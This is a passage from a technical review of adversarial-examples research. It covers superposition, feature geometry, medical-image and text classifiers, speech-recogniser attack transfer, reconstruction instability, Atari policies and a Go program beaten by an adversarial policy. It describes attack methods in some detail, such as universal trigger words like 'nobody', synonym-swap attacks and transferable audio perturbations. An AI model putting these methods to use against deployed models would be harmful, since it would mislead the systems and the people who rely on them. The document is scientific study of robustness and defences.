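They also counted the dictionary directions that were active on each image. In the last of the network's four stages, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD increase is consistent with an attack that activates many interfering features, but the autoencoder might also produce spurious activations on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they rely on proxies and that nobody can yet change superposition directly in a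 real network, so their results do not show how much of a real network's vulnerability superposition explains.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and found no uniform reduction. Let p_i be the share of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to dictionary direction i. The effective number of features is then

F = exp( −Σ p_i · ln p_i )

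Four equally active directions give F = 4, but shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. The estimate of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer. In toy models, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

On two-class versions of MNIST and the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, in some cases doubling it. On the ten-class versions, the number fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and deeper layers gained many.

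This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Interference could still cause adversarial examples, because a network can store more features while arranging them so that their overlaps do less damage. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, and that networks without it have to drop some.

### Fragile patterns or fragile encoding

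According to Ilyas and colleagues, the data and the allowed perturbations determine whether a function of the input is robust. Stevinson and colleagues argue that robustness depends on how a network encodes a feature. The same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them. In the three-class example, the evidence for class 2 is the same whichever network processes it, but only the network with overlapping directions misclassifies the altered input.

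The formal definitions cover this case. The overlapping network's score for class 2 is a different function of the input from the evidence itself, so it can be useful and non-robust even if the evidence is robust. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. If the vulnerability comes from fragile predictive patterns in the data, a network has to learn to ignore them, whereas if it comes from the encoding, a network with more room or a better arrangement of directions could become more robust while keeping all its features.

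The mislabelled-dataset experiments help distinguish these causes. A new network trained on attacks that worked only through unrelated features, like the added evidence for class 3 in the example, would learn nothing useful about class 1. Since the networks of Ilyas and colleagues learned to recognise real photographs, the perturbations must also have contained patterns that predict the target class.

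Within their own account, Gorton and Lewis's explanation is that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. The attack formula permits such a mixture. In the example, the best attack adds evidence for the target, removes evidence for the source, and changes the unrelated class. Neither paper reports training a new network on its own attacked inputs, which would show how much of each attack carries over.

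### Circles and spokes

These results assume that networks encode features as directions. Stevinson and colleagues cite substantial evidence for this, including directions found for the language of a text, the state of a board game and geographic locations. Moving a network's activations along such directions changes its output in the expected way. In their own experiments, the assumption holds for the class scores by construction, because the last layer computes each score by projecting onto a vector.

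Some properties take more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. The paper gives evidence that models use these circles to complete prompts that require calculation, such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 also has circular representations but fails at these tasks, so having a circle does not necessarily mean that a model can use it.

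When the days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction measures which day it is. Moving from Monday to Tuesday adds a different vector from moving from Thursday to Friday, which the linear representation hypothesis does not allow for one feature. A linear readout can still identify each day, because the seven points are the corners of a convex shape and a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. One can also describe the circle as superposition, with seven features in two dimensions. If the days are evenly spaced, an attacker would have to move a point only 0.43 times the circle's radius to reach the boundary with a neighbouring day, compared with 0.71 times if the seven days had perpendicular directions.

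The circle may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the activations for the seven days in three language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the activation at a day's name around this ring in an early layer and measured the effect in a late one. The late activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

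The model seems to make little use of the positions between days on the ring. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activations by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activations halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving them in a different direction, off the ring, changed it by one or two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

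This brings the weekdays closer to a set of seven directions, but the network's response is still not linear. If activations from ordinary inputs lie in regions where the rest of the network barely reacts to small changes, the interference formula may overestimate what a small attack can do. An attacker would first have to push the activations out of such a region, and the output could then change abruptly. This is an inference, because Gupta and colleagues changed the activations, not the input text. Gorton and Lewis, and Stevinson and colleagues, did attack inputs, but they studied only features encoded as directions, so none of these experiments tests an input attack on a circular or other non-linear encoding.

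### The region that a class occupies

The shape of a class can also be studied in image space, without any assumption about activations. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They measure the region's dimension mainly with the participation ratio, computed from the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

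(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

This equals the number of directions when the variance is equal in every direction, and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the natural photographs of a class had a ratio of about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, and their regions lay farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. A few of their classes had much lower ratios, and samples from these were sometimes recognisable as a horse, dog or deer, whereas samples from the ordinary network looked like noise.

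Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of image space that every image is close to it. In their toy model, the expected squared distance from a random image to a flat region with d of the space's D dimensions is at least (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this minimum is 510 for d = 10 but only 2 for d = 3,060. The region's limited size adds to the distance, but for d = 3,060 the total is still far below 512, the expected squared distance between two random images.

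The comparison with photographs is imperfect because people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a noisy photograph. The sampling method may also partly explain the high ratio for ordinary networks. The search starts from noise that varies equally in all directions, and if it needs only a small step to reach the class, the samples remain nearly as varied as the noise. The dimension and the distance would then both measure the same fragility.

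According to Salvatore and colleagues, non-robust features alone cannot explain why the whole region shrinks in robust networks. But a few strong features could lower the participation ratio considerably. Suppose the variance is 1/12 along each of 3,062 directions, as in uniform noise, and 20 along each of ten others. The participation ratio is then about 51, although the samples still vary as much as noise along the 3,062 directions. The measured variances suggest that strong features are only part of the explanation, since robust networks also compress some directions.

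We would expect these large regions if networks recognise classes by directions. A linear score accepts every image on one side of a flat boundary, however strange the image is in other respects, so its region extends without limit in every direction parallel to the boundary. Enclosing a region in 3,072 dimensions takes at least 3,073 flat boundaries, and an image must be on the correct side of all of them. A weighted sum cannot require every condition to hold, because a high value of one feature can make up for the absence of another. A classifier that accepts only images with all the necessary parts of a cat therefore needs a non-linear step, such as a separate threshold for each part.

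## Does the account hold for medical images and text classification?

The evidence for useful non-robust features comes mostly from small photographs of animals and vehicles. To test the account fairly on other data, researchers need perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged, since otherwise a changed prediction may not be an error. They also need a training set in which only non-robust features predict the label. For the account to hold, a classifier trained on that set has to beat guessing on unaltered inputs. A successful attack or defence is not enough evidence, because the attack may exploit an adversarial bug and the defence may work for reasons unrelated to predictive features.

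### Medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, from April 2026, comes close to such a test. It uses five datasets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

For each dataset, the researchers repeated the random-target version of the mislabelled-dataset experiment using convolutional networks, 32 by 32 pixel images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They perturbed only the training images that the first network classified correctly, then trained the second network on these perturbed images. Neither network started from pretrained weights, which would have brought in features from other data.

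The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a network can't score above chance by always choosing the most common class. The second network scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. It also scored well above chance on the other three datasets.

Random targets let robust features leak into the labels, and the study has no fixed-rule version to exclude this. Leakage probably does not explain the whole 48-point margin on PathMNIST, since networks on CIFAR-10 still score well above chance under the fixed rule. PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes, so if the target had to differ from the true class, it would always be the other class, as under the fixed rule. But the paper describes the robust features as uncorrelated with the new labels, which is true with two classes only if about half of the images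 keep their original label.

The researchers also trained networks adversarially to see how well robust features perform alone. They tested these networks on the original images, on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar corruptions, and under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the datasets.

| Dataset and training | Unmodified images | Corrupted images | Under AutoAttack |
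|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | below 0.1% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | below 0.1% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

According to the paper, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on unmodified images by between 2% and 12% across the datasets, and on most of them raised accuracy on corrupted images by between 8% and 33%. The networks trained only on non-robust features generally lost accuracy on corrupted images, much as the ordinary networks did. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where such a network did well even on corrupted images. A feature that an attacker can reverse may therefore still withstand blur and noise.

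The comparison does not show that the features caused the gain. The adversarial training method, TRADES, trains a network to give similar predictions on an image and a slightly altered copy, which might help against noise no matter which features the network uses. The researchers also note that training on corrupted images could narrow the gap.

Useful non-robust features also appear in tissue slides and ultrasound images, which look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, so they are evidently not peculiar to that dataset. But the inputs were still grids of brightness values, the attacker still had an ℓ∞ budget, and a convolutional network still chose among a few classes. The study also assumes that a specialist would see no change in the perturbed images. That seems likely at 4/255, but it is worth checking where a diagnosis depends on faint texture.

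### What counts as a small change to a text?

An attacker can make a slight change to every pixel of an image, but not to a word. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (natural-language processing), Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out that text is discrete and that people notice an altered letter or word more easily than an altered pixel. A small edit can also change the correct answer, as when one letter turns "now" into "not". Attackers have tried replacing words, adding sentences and introducing typing errors, which a spell-checker can often catch.

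For replaced words, researchers commonly define the allowed changes through lists of synonyms. In *S-GBT* (2026), a text x with N words has the perturbation set

S(x) = { (w′₁, …, w′_N) : each w′ᵢ is either the original word wᵢ or one of its synonyms }

A word's synonyms are defined as the k nearest words within a fixed distance in embedding space, where each word is represented by a list of numbers learned from how people use it. Together, k and the distance limit restrict the allowed changes, as ε does for images. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 9²⁰ variants, or about 12 billion billion. Some may change the meaning, because words such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

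*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested classifiers of medical publications by substituting medical concepts or synonyms at rates of 30%, 50% and 100%. Performance fell as the rate rose, and it fell further with medical concepts than with synonyms.

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues require only a set of allowed changes, so S(x) can replace the norm limit. Suppose every review in a collection contains either "film" or "movie". Positive reviews use "film" 60% of the time, and negative reviews use "movie" 60% of the time. A feature that is 1 for "film" and −1 for "movie" then has a correlation of 0.2 with the label. An attacker who may swap the two words can put "movie" in every positive review and "film" in every negative one, which lowers the correlation to −1. The feature is therefore useful and non-robust,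 even though readers can see the word and do not treat it as evidence.

### When no single word predicts the label

In text, the evidence often lies in a combination of words. Consider an invented collection made up of four sentences, in two versions with different frequencies:

| Sentence | Label | Share in version A | Share in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | Positive | 25% | 40% |
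| The film is not bad | Positive | 25% | 10% |
| The film is bad | Negative | 25% | 30% |
| The film is not good | Negative | 25% | 20% |

In version A, "good", "bad" and "not" each occur equally often in positive and negative sentences, so no single word is a useful feature. The adjective and the presence or absence of "not" together determine the label, as the two coordinates do in exclusive-or.

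Version B is closer to ordinary language, because people write "not bad" less often than "good". The adjective alone matches the label in 70% of sentences, a correlation of 0.4. The presence or absence of "not" matches it in 60%, a correlation of 0.2. A linear classifier based only on which words occur can reach 90% accuracy by labeling a sentence positive when it contains "good" without "not", and negative otherwise. It misclassifies only "not bad".

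The attacker can replace "good" with "not bad" and "bad" with "not good", which roughly preserves the meaning. Rewriting every positive sentence with "not bad" lowers the linear classifier's accuracy to 50%. The same replacements can push either word feature's correlation with the label to −1, so both are useful non-robust features. The combination of adjective and negation still gives the right label every time, so it is a robust feature, and it is non-linear in the words.

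Whether a feature is robust depends heavily on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. If the attacker may only replace "good" with words such as "fine", a feature that treats these positive adjectives alike is robust, and the linear classifier can use it safely.

### An information bottleneck as a filter

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, based a defence on the feature-based account. They placed an extra layer between BERT, a pretrained language model, and the classifier that reads its output. The layer turns BERT's output for a text X into a compressed, noisy list of numbers T. Training minimises

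classification loss + β · KL( P(T | X) ‖ Q(T) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of T for a given text differs from a simple reference distribution Q. Penalising this difference limits how much information about the text can pass through the layer, and a larger β makes the limit stricter.

They tested the defence on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), AG News (news articles on four topics) and IMDB (longer film reviews). One of the attacks, TextFooler, finds the words whose deletion most reduces the probability of the correct class and replaces them with similar words. The table gives accuracy when attacks could change at most 15% of the words.

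| Dataset | BERT, unmodified | With bottleneck, unmodified | BERT, TextFooler | With bottleneck, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2% | 93.3% | 25.3% | 37.6% |
| AG News | 94.5% | 94.2% | 9.1% | 68.6% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.8% | 52.2% |

The bottleneck also raised accuracy under three other attacks, including two that alter individual letters. Some forms of adversarial training did slightly better than the bottleneck against one of these attacks on AG News and IMDB, but combining the bottleneck with adversarial training gave the best result in every case. Without a limit on the number of changed words, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 21.1% with the bottleneck and 5.6% without it.

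Zhang and colleagues say that the layer filters out non-robust features, but they do not show that the information it removes predicts the label. The penalty applies to all information about the text, while the classification loss favors keeping whatever helps predict the label. Useful non-robust features do help, so nothing in the training objective specifically favors removing them. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, the sum x₁ + 20x₂ contains all the information about the label. An ideal bottleneck would therefore pass on a noisy version of this sum, which is the combination that makes the classifier fragile.

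The unchanged accuracy on unmodified texts supports the same conclusion. If the layer had removed features the classifier needed, accuracy should have fallen, as it did for the medical images. The layer may instead have removed fragile information that was useless or redundant, or the noise may have made the classifier less sensitive to small changes.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each word in an attacked SST-2 sentence supported the correct label, by setting the word's embedding to zero and recording how far the probability of that label fell. They added up the contributions of the words whose sentiment, as judged by people, matched that of the sentence. The total was 4.6% with the bottleneck and −7.9% without it. But this score tends to rise with accuracy, as they acknowledge, and the defended network was already more accurate on these sentences. The experiment suggests that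 the network made better use of sentiment words, without showing that it had given up predictive but fragile ones. The study therefore assumes the feature-based account without testing it.

Evidence is mixed on whether robustness lowers the accuracy of text classifiers. In the same comparison, FreeLB, a method that perturbs word embeddings during training, raised accuracy on unmodified IMDB reviews from 91.5% to 92.5%. But *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that adversarial training gradually lowered accuracy on IMDB when the training examples contained actual word replacements. The two results are compatible because a perturbed embedding need not correspond to any word.

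### Trigger words and dataset artefacts

Older work gives more direct evidence that attacks on text can exploit predictive patterns in the data. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences of words that cause a chosen error when placed in front of any input. Their search starts from a neutral word such as "the" and repeatedly replaces it. To rank the possible replacements, it estimates the change in the loss as

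(e′ − e) · ∇L

where e and e′ are the embeddings of the old and new words. This treats the loss as linear over the whole distance between two words. The estimate only has to pick out promising candidates, which the search can then try on real examples, so it need not be accurate.

For film reviews, the researchers excluded words that express sentiment. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews still lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

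They also attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis cut three models' accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less. One of the three had not been used in the search, so the attack transferred.

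To find out why such words work, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses was associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) )

This measure is zero if the word and the label are independent. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction, and most other triggers ranked near the top for their target label. A few ranked much lower, such as "conspicuous", a trigger for entailment, which was only in the 22nd percentile.

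The researchers then chose words from the dataset statistics alone. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the hypothesis lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. The feature-based account would predict that someone can construct an attack from the data without inspecting the model. The association between "tv" and contradiction is an artefact of how people wrote the hypotheses, but it still counts as a useful feature because the definition refers only to the data.

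However, these attacks may change the correct answer. Putting "nobody" or "no" in front of a sentence can negate it, and "naked" adds a claim that the premise may not support. "Tv" is better evidence, though it makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Triggers were much less effective at making models predict entailment. The best ones lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by an average of only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models associate entailment with a large word overlap between the two sentences. A fixed trigger cannot increase this overlap for every pair, because the overlap depends on the premise. If they are right, the models rely on a predictive pattern that involves both sentences, which no list of individually predictive words would include.

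### Spurious patterns in recent text classifiers

Recent research on text more often studies spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Spurious features can be robust, and a feature can also be non-robust without being spurious. For example, the choice between "film" and "movie" could predict the label equally well in every collection of reviews, but an attacker could easily swap one word for the other.

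In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) distinguish patterns in a dataset from patterns that a model uses. They have a language model propose surface patterns, such as the presence of a particular word, and use statistical tests to keep those that predict a label. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, they count the pattern as one the classifier uses.

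On MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, this procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for a related model, RoBERTa, which did not use the patterns associated with contradiction. This agrees with the reply by Engstrom and colleagues that a fragile pattern in the data does harm only if a model learns it. The edits are a better perturbation set than triggers because they are meant to preserve meaning. But they only remove patterns, and to show that a feature is non-robust, an attacker would also have to reverse its correlation with the label, for example by adding the pattern to examples of other classes.

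The procedure found no such patterns in sentiment classifiers, even though attacks on these classifiers succeed. Those attacks may exploit adversarial bugs, or predictive patterns too faint or complicated for a language model to propose.

The trade-off in the medical images has a parallel in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026). They added artificial shortcuts to AG News, book reviews and film plots, for example by inserting a word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data, 90% of the time in the other half, and never in the test data.

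They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a classifier if rescaling its scores would improve its fit to either half. With two classes, the correct weight for the inserted word is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in one half and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so no single weight is right for both. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the classifier trained with the penalty was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set, but 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut was reversed.

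Both classifiers were linear functions of the 768 activations of a fixed language model, so the weighted sum in the formal account describes them exactly. Reweighting the activations was enough to make the classifiers rely less on the shortcuts, as with the two Gaussian clouds. But the researchers had added most of these shortcuts to the data, so the results do not show how often ordinary text contains similar features.

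### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have repeated the mislabelled-dataset experiment on text. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* recently replicated it, again on CIFAR-10.

A text version could replace words in positive reviews with synonyms until a classifier labels the reviews negative, then store them with the label "negative". Negative reviews would get the reverse treatment, and a new classifier would be trained on the results. In the example above, "movie" would then always appear with the label "negative", as it does in 60% of ordinary negative reviews, so a classifier that learned this would get 60% of ordinary reviews right. "Wonderful" would usually appear with "negative" too, and a classifier that learned that would do worse than guessing on ordinary reviews. A score clearly above 50% on ordinary reviews would be good evidence for useful non-robust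 features in text.

Pretraining would complicate the test because most text classifiers start from a language model that has already learned a great deal about sentiment, whereas the medical study could train its networks from scratch. Human readers would also have to confirm that the altered positive reviews still sound positive. If a replacement made a review negative, its new label would be correct, and the classifier could learn ordinary sentiment from it.

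## Does it hold when the output is a sequence, an image or a course of action?

Ilyas and colleagues measure a feature's usefulness by its correlation with a single label. That works for classifying photographs or film reviews, but a speech recogniser returns a sentence, a medical scanner returns an image, and a game-playing program returns a long series of moves. Applying the account to these systems requires a substitute for the label.

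A general substitute is the amount by which a feature f lowers a model's average loss:

usefulness of f = E[ loss without f ] − E[ loss with f ]

A non-robust feature would be one for which this difference is positive on ordinary inputs and negative under attack. This definition works for any output that has a loss, but it makes a feature's usefulness depend on the model's other features as well as the data. If two features carry the same information, both are fully useful under the original definition, but under this one neither is useful once the model has the other.

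Each task also suggests a more specific substitute, with its own cost:

| Task | Possible substitute for the label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Each word or character in the correct transcript | No single usefulness, since a feature may help with one word and not the next |
| Image reconstruction | The true value of each pixel | No class to reverse, so errors become a matter of degree |
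| Control and games | The total reward | No correct answer for each input |

### Transfer between speech recognisers

*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) studies recognisers that cut a recording into short overlapping frames, assign a character to each, and then merge the characters, turning "hheellllo" into "hello". One could define usefulness separately for each word, but a feature would then have no fixed place in the recording, because people speak at different speeds.

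An attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular sentence must change the evidence for every word at once. According to the survey *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), most attempts to transfer gradient-based audio attacks to another model had failed. Abdullah and colleagues also found that targeted attacks did not transfer with DeepSpeech, a large recogniser, whichever component they changed.

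They learned more from a small recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies of it with the same architecture, data and random seed, attacked each copy, and counted how often another copy also output the attacker's chosen number. Then they changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers instead of hand-designed sound filters | 60% |
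| A convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one, which carries information from frame to frame | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Sequences of four numbers instead of single ones | 4% |

The 99% suggests that the copies share most of what an attack needs, at least when they learn to give a single label. The 4% for whole sentences is also compatible with many shared features. If each of four words transferred independently with a probability of 42%, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ = 3.1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because every change required new training, which may also have altered the features.

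*SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests another reason for the failures with DeepSpeech. The perturbations may have overfitted to the model the attackers used to make them.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, achieved targeted transfer between full-size speech recognisers. Most of these recognisers start with self-supervised pretraining, in which they typically learn to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. The researchers altered 85 recordings so that two recognisers pretrained this way would output a chosen sentence, adding noise with about a thousandth of the speech's power. They then tested the altered recordings on twelve other recognisers.

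| Pretraining of the attacked recogniser | Recognisers | Words matching the attacker's sentence | Word errors against the correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on similar recordings to the source networks | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, partly or wholly on other recordings | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

These scores give credit for partly correct sentences, so they are more lenient than those of Abdullah and colleagues. The difference between the rows is still large, and the recognisers' accuracy does not explain it. In a separate test, two recognisers had nearly the same error rate on unmodified speech, about 11%, but only one had self-supervised pretraining. Attacks made on a third network, also pretrained, succeeded on 43% of the characters for the pretrained recogniser and 7% for the other.

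Olivier and colleagues explain this with the feature-based account. Speech is redundant, so a network that only has to transcribe can ignore much of the signal, and two networks may ignore different parts. Predicting the recording itself requires more features, so two networks pretrained to do this should share more of them. An attack with a precise target depends on many features at once and transfers only if the overlap is large.

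They tested the last step in two ways. On CIFAR-10, an attack that specified only the network's top answer transferred more than 30% of the time. When the attack also specified the second, third and later answers, transfer fell close to the 10% expected by chance, though the attack still succeeded on the original network over 95% of the time. In speech, an attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript transferred between small recognisers 18% of the time on average, even without self-supervised pretraining.

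Both experiments support the claim that attacks with precise targets transfer less. Neither measures how many features two networks share, and Olivier and colleagues leave shared features as a hypothesis. Attacks might instead transfer because pretraining gives the networks a similar internal geometry. Speech researchers have thus invoked the feature-based explanation without testing it. To test it, they could pair slightly altered recordings with the attacker's sentences, train a new recogniser on the pairs, and see whether it can transcribe ordinary speech.

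More recently, in *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) trained public speech recognisers further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, then attacked them with perturbations made using only the public originals. The attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and it still worked after up to 1,000 hours of further training. This is a clear practical risk, but the further-trained models started from the originals' parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about whether separately trained networks learn the same features.

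Nafez and colleagues propose a defence that lowers the error rate under this attack to 27.8%. It trains mainly on perturbations that work on the public model and partly on ones that combine the gradients of both models. Ordinary adversarial training did less well against the same attack.

### Image reconstruction and the role of a boundary

CT and MRI scanners record measurements, from which software reconstructs an image. An attacker perturbs the measurements to spoil the reconstruction.

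This can happen without any classes. Suppose an image consists of two values, x₁ and x₂, each 1 or −1, and the scanner records m₁ = x₁ and m₂ = 0.01 · x₂. The software recovers x₂ by multiplying m₂ by 100. Lowering m₂ by 0.02 then turns a reconstructed 1 into −1. With x₂ in place of the label, m₂ fits the definition of a useful non-robust feature, since it determines x₂ exactly and a tiny change to m₂ reverses its sign.

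The reconstruction in this example is linear and has no decision boundary, so the sensitivity requires neither a boundary nor a non-linear network. A boundary only affects how the error appears. When x₂ is 1, a perturbation of −0.009 lowers the reconstructed value to 0.1, and one of −0.011 lowers it to −0.1. The two reconstructed images are almost equally wrong, but a classifier that reports only the sign of x₂ would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

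Greater stability reduces accuracy here. If the software multiplies m₂ by 50, the same perturbation does half as much damage, but x₂ appears at half strength even without an attack. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) study this trade-off for neural networks in general in *The troublesome kernel*. A scanner's kernel is the set of changes to an image that don't affect its measurements, and x₂ is close to being one of them. They prove that instabilities are typically not rare and can arise even from random noise. Networks may reconstruct images better than the best older methods, but doing so makes them less stable.

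Researchers disagree about how often real reconstruction networks are unstable. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun and colleagues report that deep learning typically gives unstable methods, with instabilities they say differ greatly from those of classifiers. Tiny perturbations can cause strong artefacts, small details can disappear, and additional measurements can make the image worse. By contrast, Genzel and colleagues found reconstruction networks robust. Both findings could be right for different measurements, since the example above becomes stable if the scanner records x₂ at half strength instead of a hundredth.

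*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) reports that a hybrid of a deep network and an older reconstruction method removes all three instabilities and resists adversarial attacks. If so, instability depends on both what the measurements contain and how the software uses them.

This work offers its own explanations and does not test the feature-based account, but the mislabelled-dataset experiment has a natural counterpart. A researcher could perturb measurements until a network reconstructs a detail that is absent, then train a new network to produce these false images from the perturbed measurements. If the new network reconstructs real details from ordinary measurements, the perturbations contained useful non-robust features. In the two-value example, the new network would reconstruct real details because it would also learn to multiply m₂ by 100.

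### Shared directions in Atari games

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and nobody labels the correct action for each moment. A perturbation may change an action without doing any harm. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, therefore judges perturbations by the total reward of a game:

R = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

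Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and γ gives later rewards less weight. A direction in the space of screen images is highly sensitive if a small change along it greatly lowers the expected R, while a change of the same size in a random direction hardly affects the expected R.

Korkmaz trained networks to play six Atari games. Korkmaz used an attack to find a small perturbation that changed the network's action on a single screen from one game, then added it to every screen of a different game. The table gives the loss of score on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as always choosing the worst action). The sparse attack concentrates its changes on fewer pixels than the standard one.

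| Game played | Sparse attack from another game | Standard attack from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Korkmaz concludes that the games share non-robust features. The evidence is uneven, because the standard attack did no more harm than noise in three of the six games. The random noise is also a weak control for the sparse attack, because it spreads over the whole screen. A fairer comparison would use sparse noise or the same perturbation with its pixels shuffled. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the networks are simply sensitive to any strong change in a few pixels.

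Perturbations made on ordinary networks also harmed adversarially trained ones, with losses of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. But in the image experiments of Mądry and colleagues, such perturbations barely affected an adversarially trained network. Either adversarial training works less well in these games, or the perturbations exploit something other than the fragile patterns that adversarial training discourages.

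In JamesBond, the sparse attack caused a reward loss of only 0.10 when it computed a new perturbation for every screen, but 0.61 when it reused a single perturbation from a random screen. The single perturbation kept pushing the network towards one action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough over obstacles, whereas the new ones caused scattered errors. Reward therefore measures the combined effect of many actions, not how strongly a perturbation affects any one of them.

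Korkmaz regards a consistent push towards one action as evidence that the network uses a non-robust feature to choose it. But a linear policy can produce such a push from its weights alone. Suppose the policy chooses the action a with the highest score w_a · s, where s is the state of the game. Adding ε · w_b to the state raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖² in every state. Korkmaz proves that w_b is a highly sensitive direction if b is a bad choice in many rewarding states and the weights of different actions are not too similar.

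The study tests for shared sensitivity, which the account predicts, but not for usefulness. Showing usefulness would require a new network to learn to play from screens in which only the perturbations indicate the right action.

### Go programs that misjudge a ring of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker makes only legal moves, and the resulting positions are not slightly altered versions of ordinary ones, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to defend in time. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives a win rate of 97.3% against KataGo at a superhuman level of search.

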